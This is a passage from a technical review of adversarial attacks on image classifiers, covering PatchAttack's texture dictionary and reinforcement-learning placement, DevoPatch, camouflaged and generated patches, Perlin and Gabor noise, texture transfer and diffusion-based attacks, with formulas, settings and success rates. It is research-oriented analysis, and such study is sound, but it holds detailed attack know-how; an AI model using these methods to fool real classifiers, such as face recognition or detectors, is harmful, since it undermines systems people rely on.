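Yang and colleagues presented PatchAttack at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020, and several later papers on patches use it for comparison. The attacker first builds a dictionary of synthetic textures, 30 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Then, for each picture, a small neural network learns by trial and error which texture to use, which piece to cut from it and where to paste that piece. Yang and colleagues call this version TPA (texture-based patch attack) to distinguish it from a version that uses plain grey or coloured patches.

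### Building the dictionary

The raw material is ImageNet's training set, with about 1,300 photographs per class. A photograph of a lionfish usually also shows water and coral, whose textures would do little to produce the label "lionfish". Yang and colleagues therefore mask each photograph with Grad-CAM, a method for finding the regions that contribute most to a network's score for a class. Grad-CAM gives each feature map k a weight, which is the average effect of the map's values A_kp on the class score y over all M positions p:

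α_k = (1/M) Σ_p ∂y/∂A_kp

The heat at each position is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero:

H_p = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_kp)

Yang and colleagues take the feature maps from the fifth and last block of VGG-19, rescale the heat to between 0 and 1, and keep only the regions above 0.8. This high threshold probably removes much of the object along with the background. The remaining part contributed most to VGG-19's score and, for an animal, may be its face. The mask therefore makes the textures more distinctive, but also more likely to contain eyes and other small parts.

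The next step is to compute Gram matrices for what remains, using the second layer in each of VGG-19's first four blocks. These layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters, so the four matrices together hold 348,160 numbers per photograph, nearly half of them duplicates because G_ij equals G_ji. The k-means algorithm then sorts the photographs of each class into 30 clusters. It starts with 30 provisional centres, assigns each photograph to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its photographs, and repeats the last two steps. A cluster holds about 43 photographs on average, and its centre becomes the description of one texture.

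A Gram matrix is a sum over positions, so averaging the matrices of several photographs gives, apart from scale and the seams, the matrix of those photographs laid side by side. One dictionary texture can therefore mix patterns from dozens of pictures. If a class contained both red and white flowers, a single average would blend them, but 30 clusters can keep them in separate textures.

Finally, the attacker synthesises one texture per cluster using the method of Gatys and colleagues, with 10,000 steps per texture. The full dictionary of 30,000 textures takes 300 million steps, but the attacker builds it only once and without querying the target classifier. An attacker who wants a single target label needs only that class's 30 textures.

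Yang and colleagues left VGG-19 out of their tests to see whether its textures would work on other networks. For comparison, they also built a dictionary by using VGG-19's gradients to optimise one patch per class, each covering about 9% of the picture. These patches produced the target label for 98.2% of images on VGG-19, but for no more than 1.7% on any of four other networks. The comparison favours the synthetic textures, since the attack uses thousands of queries per image to place them, and Yang and colleagues report no such search for the optimised patches. Even so, the patches' near-total failure on other networks suggests that gradient-optimised patterns depend on details of the network they came from.

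### Learning where to paste which texture

For each picture, the attacker trains a new agent, the term in reinforcement learning for a program that learns from rewards. Here the agent is an LSTM, a network that produces outputs in sequence and takes earlier outputs into account, followed by one further layer. It makes five choices per patch:

1. the patch's vertical position in the picture
2. its horizontal position in the picture
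3. the texture, out of the target class's 30
4. the vertical position of the crop within that texture
5. the horizontal position of the crop within that texture

For each choice, the agent outputs a probability for every option, and the program draws one option at random. Multiplying the probabilities of the five options drawn gives P, the probability of that exact patch. The program pastes the patch, submits the picture and computes a reward from the scores that come back:

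targeted: r = ln p_target

untargeted: r = ln(1 − p_true)

The loss for training the agent is the policy-gradient loss, which Yang and colleagues combine with baseline subtraction:

L = −(r − b) · ln P

The baseline b is usually an average of recent rewards. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every reward is negative or zero. Without the baseline, reducing the loss would make almost every sampled patch less likely, including the good ones. With it, patches that do better than average become more likely and the rest less likely.

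Suppose patch A leaves the target label's probability at 0.01 and patch B raises it to 0.20. Their rewards are −4.6 and −1.6, which average −3.1. Subtracting this average as a baseline gives A a score of −1.5 and B a score of +1.5. Suppose also that the agent has only these two options, gives each a probability of 50%, and uses a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.1. If the program draws only B, an update with the raw reward lowers B's probability to 46%, even though B is the better patch, while an update with the baseline raises it to 54%. If the program draws each patch once, B's probability rises to 57% with or without the baseline. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the average direction of learning unchanged and removes much of the noise from individual draws.

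The logarithm also helps at the start of a targeted attack, when the target class's probability may be tiny. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much reward as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so the agent gets a clear signal long before the label changes.

The agent makes only five choices for each patch, whereas an attacker who set every colour value of a 4% patch freely would have to search 6,075 values as well as the position. If the texture images are also 224 pixels wide, the five choices allow about 31 billion different patches. That is still far too many to try, but 6,075 values with 256 levels each allow a number of patches more than 14,000 digits long. However, the agent cannot adjust individual pixels. It has to find a suitable piece among textures that someone prepared without seeing the picture.

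### Adding patches until the label changes

One patch is often not enough, so the attacker can add more. When the first agent's reward has almost stopped changing, the attacker fixes that agent's patch in place and trains a second agent on the altered picture. This repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches the maximum number of patches. All patches are squares of one fixed size, so the reward needs no penalty for area.

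Yang and colleagues name each setting after its limits on the number and size of patches. N8_2% allows at most eight patches of 2% of the picture each, or 16% in total, and N10_4% allows at most ten of 4% each, or 40% in total.

The main tests covered four undefended convolutional networks, with limits of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones.

| Network | Accuracy, before and after (untargeted, N8_2%) | Area | Queries | Target label reached (targeted, N10_4%) | Area | Queries |
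|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.8% → 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.1% → 0.3% | 3.13% | 1,001 | 99.9% | 10.19% | 8,953 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.2% → 0.5% | 3.25% | 1,088 | 99.7% | 9.60% | 8,223 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.8% → 0.3% | 2.74% | 756 | 99.9% | 10.39% | 8,948 |

The two halves of the table use different patch sizes. When both attacks use 4% patches, the untargeted attack on ResNet-50 covers 5.06% of the picture and takes 1,137 queries, while the targeted attack covers about twice the area and takes nearly eight times as many queries.

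The targeted results on ResNet-50 show that the attacker can also choose between covering less of the image and making fewer queries. The number of patches in the next table is the average area divided by the patch size, which is a slight underestimate if patches overlap.

| Patch size | Target label reached | Average area | Patches per image | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.6% | 7.80% | 3.9 | 15,728 |
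| 4% | 99.7% | 9.97% | 2.5 | 8,643 |
| 10% | 100% | 15.36% | 1.5 | 3,747 |

Large patches cover more of the picture than necessary, but fewer patches mean fewer agents to train.

### Later tests with other limits

The textures do much worse when every image has the same small area limit. In the 2023 conference paper *CamoPatch*, Williams and Li allowed each attack one square of 40 by 40 pixels (3.2% of the picture) and 10,000 queries. TPA changed ResNet-50's label on 61% of the images that the model had initially classified correctly. In the original untargeted test, with almost the same average area and the same query limit, the success rate was 99.6%. The most likely reason is that the original test averaged 3.1% but let TPA cover up to 16% of hard images, while the fixed patch covered the same area of every image.

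TPA falls further behind when the area is smaller still. In figures that Gupta and colleagues take from an earlier paper, its success rate on ResNet-50 with a 1% area limit and 10,000 queries is 51.0% untargeted and 7.6% targeted, compared with 88.2% and 10.8% for Patch-RS. A 1% patch is 22 pixels wide, so it holds little of a class's texture, and setting pixels freely, as Patch-RS does, probably helps more.

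The ranking reverses when the attacker sees only the top label and may cover much more of the picture. In *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) ran both attacks on ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, with patches covering 24% of the image and a limit of 50,000 queries. They converted each label into artificial scores, which change only when the label does. TPA produced the target label on 82.0% of images and Patch-RS on 0.1%. Patch-RS improves a pattern in small steps, and without real scores it has no way to measure whether a step helped. TPA starts from pieces that already contain features of the target class, so it can succeed by chance before it gets any useful feedback. TPA also reached 71.8% on the transformer ViT-B/16, which shows that textures made with a convolutional network can work on a very different design.

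### What the attacker needs

PatchAttack needs class probabilities, including the target label's in a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, the reward depends only on the correct label's probability. That label usually has the highest score until the attack succeeds, so a service that returned only its top label and that label's score would be enough. Yang and colleagues do not specify which class's textures an untargeted attack uses. Chen and colleagues, who follow their set-up, choose a wrong class at random.

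The attacker also needs photographs of every class in the dictionary. Yang and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet's training set, on which the four target networks were also trained. Chen and colleagues object that nobody could get the complete training set of a real black-box model. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it matters less for the method, since photographs of classes such as lionfish are easy to find elsewhere. No published result shows whether a dictionary built from other photographs would work as well.

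Finally, the attacker must know the list of class labels, which is easy to get for a public benchmark. A commercial service may never publish its list, but an attacker who wants one particular wrong label needs to know only that label.

### Patches cut from photographs

Chen and colleagues' attack, DevoPatch, does not use a dictionary. It cuts a rectangle from a photograph that the model already assigns to the target class and pastes it at the same coordinates in the picture under attack. It therefore searches over only four whole numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners, which also determine the patch's size. PatchAttack instead fixes the size and chooses the crop and its position separately.

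The search begins with large rectangles, which make the model give the target label, and shrinks them while that label holds. It keeps ten candidate rectangles and creates new ones by differential evolution:

v_new = v_best + (v_j − v_q) + κ

Here v_best is the smallest successful rectangle so far, v_j and v_q are two others, and κ changes each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1. If the new rectangle still produces the target label and is smaller than the largest of the ten, it replaces the largest. The search doesn't need probabilities because it uses the area as the score.

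DevoPatch succeeded on every image in the main tests, but its design makes that almost inevitable. If about ten random rectangles fail at the start, the program uses one that covers nearly the whole picture with the target photograph. The patch's area is therefore more informative than the success rate. On ResNet-152, the final patch covered an average of 23.8% of the picture after about 1,260 queries in targeted attacks, and 10.0% after about 1,350 in untargeted ones. A patch covering 24% of the picture has the area of a square about 110 pixels wide, and it is cut from a real photograph of another object. In many of these pictures, a viewer might reasonably accept the target label, so the result is better evidence of how a classifier chooses between two visible objects than of hidden weaknesses.

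The attack does not depend on ImageNet photographs. It again succeeded every time with images collected from the internet, and on ResNet-152 the patches covered an average of 25.6% of the image, against 24.1% with ImageNet photographs. Photographic patches also transfer to other networks better than optimised ones. Chen and colleagues made targeted patches against each of three networks and tried them on two others. The photographic patches produced the target label on 10% to 20% of images, while patches optimised with gradients and pasted in the same places did so on at most 0.2%. This agrees with the failure of Yang and colleagues' gradient-made dictionary.

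In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) searched for photographs that work at random positions in many pictures of a class. This offers some evidence of how much of such an attack's success comes from the content and how much from fitting it to each picture. Their 265,457 candidates included 57,500 images from OpenSurfaces, a collection of surfaces and materials. Their method, SNAFUE, is not a black-box attack. It first uses gradients to create ten synthetic patches for a pair of classes, then finds the 300 photographs that produce the most similar activity inside the target network, and keeps the ten that raise the target label's probability most. It discards any photograph for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely labels, so the chosen patches do not simply show the target.

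Pictures of cats, for example, made the network label envelopes as cartons, and parallel lines pushed other objects towards "spatula". But few of the pasted photographs worked reliably. Between classes that the network already tended to confuse, 6.9% of the chosen patches succeeded on at least half of the pictures. Crops from the middle of ordinary target-class photographs, which Casper and colleagues used as a control, did so 10.4% of the time. Between clothing and traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 reached that mark. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), a companion paper, also reports a more generous measure, which counts a pair of similar classes as vulnerable if any chosen photograph fools the network on at least one picture. All but one of 5,000 pairs met this standard.

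These results show that content from the target class rarely overrides a picture when pasted at random. PatchAttack uses hundreds or thousands of queries to find a suitable piece and position for each picture, and adds more patches when one fails. Its near-perfect success rates therefore depend on that whole procedure and not on the textures alone. However, the procedure does not have to be sophisticated, since Yang and colleagues found that random sampling from the same dictionary succeeded almost as often, though it needed more queries.

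### Camouflaged and generated patches

An attacker can also make the patch imitate the area it covers, instead of adding the target class's appearance. Williams and Li build a patch from 100 semi-transparent circles, each described by two numbers for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. Their search therefore sets 700 values, compared with five in PatchAttack and the 4,800 colour values in a 40 by 40 patch. At each step, the program changes the circles slightly and keeps the change if it lowers the classifier's margin. Once the classifier mislabels the image, the program instead favours changes that bring the patch closer to the original pixels. Every fifth query tests a new position for the patch.

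Against ResNet-50, these patches succeeded on 90% of images, compared with 61% for TPA under the same limits. They also differed much less from the parts of the image they covered, with an average distance of 0.08 on the paper's L2 scale, against 0.61 for TPA. An untargeted attack therefore doesn't need the texture of another class. Pattern may still matter, because the patches have a pattern of their own.

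*CapGen* (2024) also aims for camouflage but uses gradients. It restricts the patch to a few base colours taken from the surroundings and optimises the probability that each pixel takes each colour. The colours help the patch blend in, while their arrangement fools the model.

Other attackers use image generators. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) train a network to turn an ordinary seed image into a patch. The training loss rewards a high probability for the target label and keeps the patch's pixels and VGG-16 features close to the seed's. The attack places the patch at the point with the highest value in a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50. With 32 by 32 patches, which cover 2% of the picture, the reported success rate against ResNet-50 is 97.8% at that point and 5.0% at a random position.

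Such a large effect of position would matter for any patch attack, but the evidence for it has problems. Kazoom and colleagues define success as reaching the target label in the main text, but as causing any wrong label in an appendix. For what appears to be the same test with patches in the centre, one table gives 79.9% and another 99.9%. They also describe the attack as black-box, yet training follows the gradient of the target label's probability, which requires the weights of the victim or a substitute model. When the victim is ResNet-50, the network that guides the placement has the same architecture. These success rates are therefore not comparable with PatchAttack's.

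*Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid et al., 2023) combines a generator with a true black-box search. The generator is a generative adversarial network, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and the attack searches over that list without gradients. The generator acts as a kind of continuous dictionary, so no textures need to be stored in advance. But the attack targets object detectors, which locate objects in a scene as well as naming them. The diffusion-based patch attacks described in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) also target detectors. They use a generator that forms an image by gradually removing noise, and alter its internal values so that the finished patch misleads the detector. Making a detector miss a person is a different goal from changing a classifier's label, so success at one is only indirect evidence about the other.

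## Attacks that spread a texture over the whole image

An attacker can change the texture of the whole image instead of pasting patches onto it. They can do this by adding a faint computed pattern or by shifting the image's texture towards that of another photograph. The faint pattern is especially useful for testing the argument about texture, because it adds texture while barely changing any colour value.

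### Perlin and Gabor noise

Computer graphics programs make surfaces look natural with procedural noise, a pattern computed from a short formula. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) tested two kinds of procedural noise by adding them to photographs.

Perlin noise starts from a square grid with a random direction, an arrow of length 1, at every corner. To find the value p(x, y) at a point, the program takes the four nearest corners and multiplies each arrow by the offset from that corner to the point (a dot product). It then blends the four results with a smooth weight, s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, so that no grid lines show. Co and colleagues add up several copies at finer and finer scales and pass the total through a sine:

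S(x, y) = Σ_n p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λ_x, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λ_y), for n = 1 to Ω

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y))

The wavelengths λ_x and λ_y stretch the pattern horizontally and vertically, and Ω, the number of copies, ranges from 1 to 4. The sine is the colour map, which takes the pattern from light to dark and back each time S changes by 1/φ, so a high φ turns gentle slopes in S into thin, sharp bands.

Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped wave, the Gabor kernel, at random points (x_i, y_i) and adds them up:

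g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)]

S(x, y) = (1/ξ) Σ_n Σ_i g(x − x_i, y − y_i; σ, λ, ω + nπ/ξ), for n = 1 to ξ

Here σ sets how quickly the stripes fade, λ their spacing and ω their angle. The whole number ξ, from 1 to 12, sets how many directions the stripes take. A final step evens out the contrast.

Each pattern therefore depends on only four numbers, apart from the random draws. Both kinds are textures in the statistical sense.

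Co and colleagues allow no colour value to change by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 6%. This keeps the texture's L-infinity norm small, although 16/255 is four times the 4/255 limit common for ImageNet defences. The L2 norm can be large. If every value in a 224 by 224 image changed by the full 16/255, the L2 norm would be 24, not far below the 31 of the example patch that changed 4% of the pixels by 0.4.

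### One pattern for many pictures

The main test used 5,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. Co and colleagues generated 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns with random parameters and added each one to every image. As a baseline, they used 10,000 patterns of random pixel noise, in which every colour value moves up or down by the full 16.

The table gives error rates on four undefended networks. The "One Perlin pattern" column is for one of the strongest patterns. In the last three columns, an image counts as an error if any pattern of that column's kind fooled the network.

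| Network | Untouched images | One Perlin pattern | Any of 1,000 Perlin | Any of 1,000 Gabor | Any of 10,000 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 55.7% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 93.6% | 89.2% | 46.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 87.0% | 81.1% | 38.7% |

These rates include images that the networks got wrong anyway. The single Perlin pattern changed 81% of the originally correct predictions on VGG-19, 70% on ResNet-50, 66% on Inception v3 and 48% on Inception-ResNet v2. An attacker can apply the pattern without seeing the image or querying the network, although finding a strong pattern takes some testing beforehand.

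A typical pattern is weaker but still effective. On Inception v3, the median Perlin pattern gave an error rate of 57.7% and the median Gabor pattern 49.1%. Random pixel noise gave 27.0%, less than five percentage points above the rate for untouched images.

The Perlin noise and the random noise have the same L-infinity limit, and the random noise has the largest L2 norm that this limit allows, so the advantage of Perlin noise must come from its pattern rather than its size. Strictly speaking, random pixel noise is also a texture, since its statistics are the same everywhere in the image. The result is therefore about which textures work, not whether texture itself helps.

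The patterns mostly do not work by resembling a particular class. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label appeared on no more than 10% of images. However, when the strongest Gabor pattern fooled Inception v3, the network's label was "window screen" 37.8% of the time, and Perlin patterns often produced "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain". Another Gabor pattern fooled the network almost as often, but only 6.0% of those errors were "quilt", its most common label.

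Co and colleagues suggest that the patterns activate simple early-layer features, such as edge detectors, across the whole picture, and they think a reliance on texture does not fully explain the effect. Their label counts support this view, because a pattern that worked by adding the texture of a class should push most images towards that class, which these patterns did not do. PatchAttack's textures are made to work that way, so the two attacks probably exploit different weaknesses.

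### Choosing a pattern with Bayesian optimisation

An attacker who can query the classifier can also look for a pattern suited to one picture. With only four parameters to set, Co and colleagues could use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. It works as follows:

1. Try a few settings and record the probability that the classifier gives the correct label.
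2. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results. For every untried setting, it gives a predicted probability μ and an uncertainty s, which grows with distance from the settings already tried.
3. Work out how much each untried setting can be expected to improve on the best result so far, and try the most promising one.
4. Add the new result, refit the model and repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

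The expected improvement in step 3 has a formula. If f is the lowest probability found so far and γ = (f − μ)/s, then

EI = s · [γΦ(γ) + N(γ)]

where N is the standard bell curve and Φ(γ) is the area under it to the left of γ.

Suppose the best pattern so far has lowered the classifier's score for "leopard" to 0.40. The model predicts a score of 0.38 for setting A, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.45 for setting B, with an uncertainty of 0.20. The program tries B because its expected improvement is 0.057, compared with 0.022 for A. B's predicted score is worse, but its large uncertainty means that the actual score could be far lower than predicted, which is almost certainly not the case for A.

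The Perlin version, limited to 100 queries per image, succeeded against Inception v3 on 91.6% of the images that the network had labelled correctly. Successful attacks took 7.0 queries on average. Counting each failure as 100 queries would raise the average to about 15.

| Method | Query limit | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 |
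| Perlin noise, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 |
| Perlin noise, random settings | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 |
| Gabor noise, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 83.1% | 9.8 |
| Bandits, a gradient-estimating attack | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 |
| Bandits | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 |

Much of the attack's success comes from the Perlin noise itself. Random settings eventually fooled as many images as those chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which only saved queries. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 queries increased the success rate by only 1.2 points, probably because no four-parameter pattern works on the remaining images. The bandits attack, which can change every pixel separately, fools more images than Perlin noise once it has enough queries.

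The search minimises the correct label's probability, so the attacker needs access to at least that probability. A search for one pattern to use on many images needs only the top label for each image, because it maximises the share of images fooled. Co and colleagues ran this version on 50 images, and the resulting Perlin pattern gave an error rate of 71.4% on the 5,000 test images. About one random pattern in 50 does as well, so the search is a modest improvement over picking patterns at random.

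All these attacks are untargeted. Co and colleagues think patterns could be used to target a few labels such as "window screen", but four parameters are unlikely to be enough to reach most of the others.

### Texture transferred from another photograph

tAdv, the texture-transfer attack of Bhattad and colleagues, gives an image some of the texture of a photograph from the target class. A randomly chosen photograph works but leaves visible flaws, so the attack first selects the target-class photograph whose network features are closest to those of the image under attack. The image's texture then needs little change to match the photograph's.

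The texture measure is a variant of the Gram matrix that compares two neighbouring layers, m and n, instead of one layer with itself:

G_ij = Σ_p f^m_ip · (Uf^n)_jp

Here f^m_ip is the response of feature i in layer m at position p, and U enlarges the coarser layer n to the same grid. An entry is large when a fine feature and a coarser one respond in the same places. Bhattad and colleagues found that these cross-layer matrices gave more natural pictures than ordinary ones. They used one layer from each of VGG-19's five blocks.

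The program then changes the picture's pixels to reduce a joint loss:

L = α · L_texture + β · L_label

L_texture is the mismatch between the matrices of the two pictures, and L_label is −ln p_target, which falls as the target label's probability rises. In the standard setting, α is 250 and β is 0.001. tAdv omits the term that ordinary style transfer uses to preserve the content. It starts from the original picture and stops after 14 steps, before the result begins to look like a painting.

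Reducing L_label requires the classifier's gradients, so tAdv is a white-box attack. On images from just ten classes, it produced the target label 98.0% of the time on ResNet-50 and more than 99% of the time on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. Its perturbations had an average L-infinity norm of 0.20, about three times the limit for the procedural noise.

The attack is black-box only when used as a transfer attack, in which images made on one network are tried on another. The highest success rates, 33% and 35%, were on VGG-19, but the texture loss already uses that network's features, so it is not a truly unknown target. On the other two networks, 20% to 25% of the images succeeded. Images made on ResNet-50 fooled the deeper ResNet-152 only 10.9% of the time.

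Texture does not seem to be essential to this transfer. Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring attack adds no texture, yet it had similar success rates on other networks, 18% to 31%. Two standard attacks that make small pixel changes succeeded 11% to 17% of the time.

They also ran tAdv with β set to zero, which removes the classifier from the loss and leaves only texture, so the results help show whether the attack needs the gradients at all. On ResNet-50, it still produced the target label on 25.0% of images with α at 250, much like the transfer rates. With α at 500, the figure is 99.6%, which would mean that an attacker could fool ResNet-50 almost every time without gradients or queries. The 99.6% figure is doubtful because, for every α from 500 up, the results with β at zero are identical to those with β at 0.0001, which may be a copying error. Also, images made with α at 1,000 fooled ResNet-152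 only 19.1% of the time, although texture alone supposedly fooled ResNet-50 on 95.9% of images at that setting.

### The user study

Bhattad and colleagues tested whether people notice the changes by showing online workers an original and its attacked version for three seconds and asking which was more realistic. They used 200 attacked images for each attack and 598 workers in total. If people could not tell the two apart, they would choose the attacked image 50% of the time. Workers chose the tAdv image 43.3% of the time, and stronger settings lowered this only to 40.6%.

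The scores also depended heavily on what the pictures showed. A gradient attack with small changes averaged 0.50, the score expected if nobody could see the changes, but it scored 0.27 in the photocopier class and 0.75 in the merganser class. Comparing attacks within each class avoids this problem. A longer version of tAdv scored below the gradient attack in nine of the ten classes, so people probably did see slight flaws in the transferred texture.

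### Later noise patterns

Procedural noise needs no training and little computing power, which has helped keep it in use. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) still uses Perlin noise as its test attack, though against detectors rather than classifiers.

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, tried two other patterns from computer graphics. Simplex noise is similar to Perlin noise, but in two dimensions it uses triangles instead of squares, which removes a visible directional bias. Worley noise scatters random points and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest one, producing a cell-like pattern. Both change the image's texture without any queries to the classifier.

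With changes of at most 0.0465, or about 12/255, ResNet-50 misclassified 61.6% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images under Worley noise with 100 points, and up to 54.3% under simplex noise. These rates again include images that the network got wrong without any noise. If that share was about 26%, as in Co and colleagues' test, the Worley noise turned a little under half of the correct predictions into errors. Yan and colleagues report that their patterns beat Perlin noise, but they kept its parameters nearly fixed, and Co and colleagues had found large differences between settings.

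In Co and colleagues' test, Worley noise gave VGG-19 an error rate of 62%, compared with 29% to 40% for three gradient attacks crafted on Inception v3 and transferred to VGG-19. VGG-19 mislabelled 29% of untouched images, so the weakest gradient attack probably had almost no effect.

A whole-image pattern can be optimised instead of generated from a formula. In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used gradients to train a single pattern for all images, with changes of at most 10/255. They then trained a small tile and repeated it across the picture, which makes the pattern more strictly a texture. On ResNet-50, the full-size pattern changed the label of 80.3% of images. An 8 by 8 arrangement of 28-pixel tiles changed 92.7%, but 7-pixel tiles changed only 54.0%.

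Tiling also helped against networks that the attacker had not used to make the patterns. Patterns made on ResNet-50 changed 53.0% of VGG-19's labels without tiling and 80.1% with the 28-pixel tiles. The tiled patterns are therefore effective as a transfer attack, although the attacker needs full access to the network used to make them.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to class-specific textures. Their full-size pattern looked like coral, and ResNet-50 labelled it "coral". When they pasted four copies of one coral-like piece over the pattern's less distinctive centre, the rate rose from 80.3% to 84.3%. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the procedural noise provides. But a tile has far fewer values to train than a full-size pattern, so the gain may instead come from less overfitting to the 1,000 training images.

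### Style transfer after tAdv

*Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (2022) describes an attack similar to tAdv. It also matches cross-layer statistics from VGG-19, but its loss has only style and content terms, with none for the classifier. The attack therefore changes texture and the colours those statistics record, and relies on the choice of source image to mislead the classifier.

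*StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to video. It picks a style image with colours similar to those of the video, restyles every frame, and then refines the result with a gradient-free search that needs only the top label and its score. Half of the restyled videos in the untargeted tests fooled the classifier before the search began. The restyling changes both colour and texture, without a pixel-norm limit, so its success can't be credited to texture alone.

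Other attacks use style transfer without adding a visible style. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2023) restyles copies of the picture only while computing gradients, so that the final noise is less specific to one network. In *StyLess*, Liang and Xiao (2023) try to keep the noise from relying on style features at all. They report that this improves transfer to unknown networks, which suggests that style features do not carry over well from one network to another.

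### Searching inside a diffusion model

Some attacks also use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DevoPatch, use one in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* to attack a given photograph with only the classifier's probabilities. The program converts the photograph into the generator's compressed code and runs the generator's last five steps backwards, which makes the code partly noisy. It then removes the noise one step at a time. Before the first step and after each one, a score-based search nudges the code to raise the probability of the most likely wrong label. The remaining steps tend to turn these changes into plausible detail.

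The attack uses at most 720 queries per image, in six searches of up to 120 queries each. The strongest basic version cut the average accuracy of eleven undefended networks from 89.4% to 12.1%, turning about 86% of their correct predictions into errors. The attack's success depends heavily on the search method, and one that changes a single number in the code at a time left accuracy at 70.8%.

A variant also steers the generator towards the classifier's second-ranked label. This lowered average accuracy to 6.1%, but it made the images differ more from natural photographs on a standard statistical measure, and it can add visible features of that class.

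The attack limits changes to the code but not to the final pixels, and nothing in it specifically targets texture. Chen and colleagues judged from examples that it mainly alters fine textures, such as terrain and a licence plate. However, the characters on a licence plate are small shapes, and no measurement separates changes in texture from changes in shape or colour.

Earlier diffusion attacks, which transfer images from a substitute network, can change an image much more. In the same set of examples, the diffusion attack ACA redrew one picture's background and added an extra aircraft, while two versions of another, APA, distorted a brick wall and left scribble-like marks on a racetrack. NCF, which is not a diffusion attack, changes only colours and left average accuracy at 58.4%.

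## How patches are searched for without gradients

An attacker who uses patches chooses up to four things: where the patches go, what shape and size they are, how many there are, and what they contain. PatchAttack makes these choices with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Most other attacks involve no training. The attacker tries a change and uses the classifier's scores to decide whether to keep it.

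An attacker could also estimate the gradient from queries, by adding a little random noise to the patch in one query, subtracting the same noise from the original patch in another, and comparing the two scores. Croce and colleagues tried this with 20 by 20 pixel patches. Each step took 11 queries, ten for five comparisons and one to test a new position, so a limit of 10,000 queries allowed about 900 steps. The attack changed ResNet-50's label on 40.6% of images, about half the rate of their random search.

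The table shows what the main methods vary.

| Method | Position | Shape and size | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | Searched | Rectangles of any proportions | Three | One fixed colour |
| Patch-RS | Searched | One fixed square | One | Every pixel |
| IMPACT | Searched | Searched, irregular | Searched | Searched |
| STROKE | Searched | Thin rectangles of fixed size at any angle | Grows during the attack | One colour per rectangle |
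| PatchAttack | Searched | Squares of fixed size | Grows during the attack | A crop from a stored texture |

### Metropolis–Hastings sampling

The oldest of these methods comes from Fawzi and Frossard, in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (2016). They wanted to diagnose classifiers by finding ordinary disturbances, such as shifts and occlusions, that cause errors. In their occlusion test, three rectangles blank out part of the picture. Each rectangle has two corners with two coordinates each, so a list θ of 12 numbers describes all three. The search favours lists with a high value of

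π(θ) = (1 − p_true(θ)) · exp(−O(θ)/σ²)

where p_true is the probability of the correct label, O is the number of covered pixels and σ sets how strongly the formula penalises area. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with three random rectangles.
2. Add a small random amount to each of the 12 numbers.
3. Query the classifier with the new rectangles and compute π.
4. If π has risen, accept the new rectangles. If it has fallen, accept them with a probability equal to the new π divided by the old one.
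5. Repeat, 1,000 times in the original test.

Suppose the classifier gives the true class, "leopard", a probability of 80% with the current rectangles, so 1 − p_true is 0.20. Ignoring area, the search always accepts a candidate that lowers this probability to 70%, because 0.30 is more than 0.20. If a candidate raises it to 90%, the search has a 50% chance of accepting it, because 0.10 is half of 0.20. Accepting some worse candidates helps the search escape arrangements that no small change can improve.

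Once the classifier is fooled, 1 − p_true is close to 1 and can hardly rise, so the area penalty is the only term that still favours smaller rectangles. Fawzi and Frossard give σ as 2,000. With the formula as printed, the penalty for covering 10,000 extra pixels would lower π by only 0.25%. They may have meant σ² = 2,000, in which case the same penalty would lower π by more than 99%.

The occlusion test on a face-recognition network was reported with examples instead of a success rate. A fairly small box over the nose often made the network identify the face as a different person.

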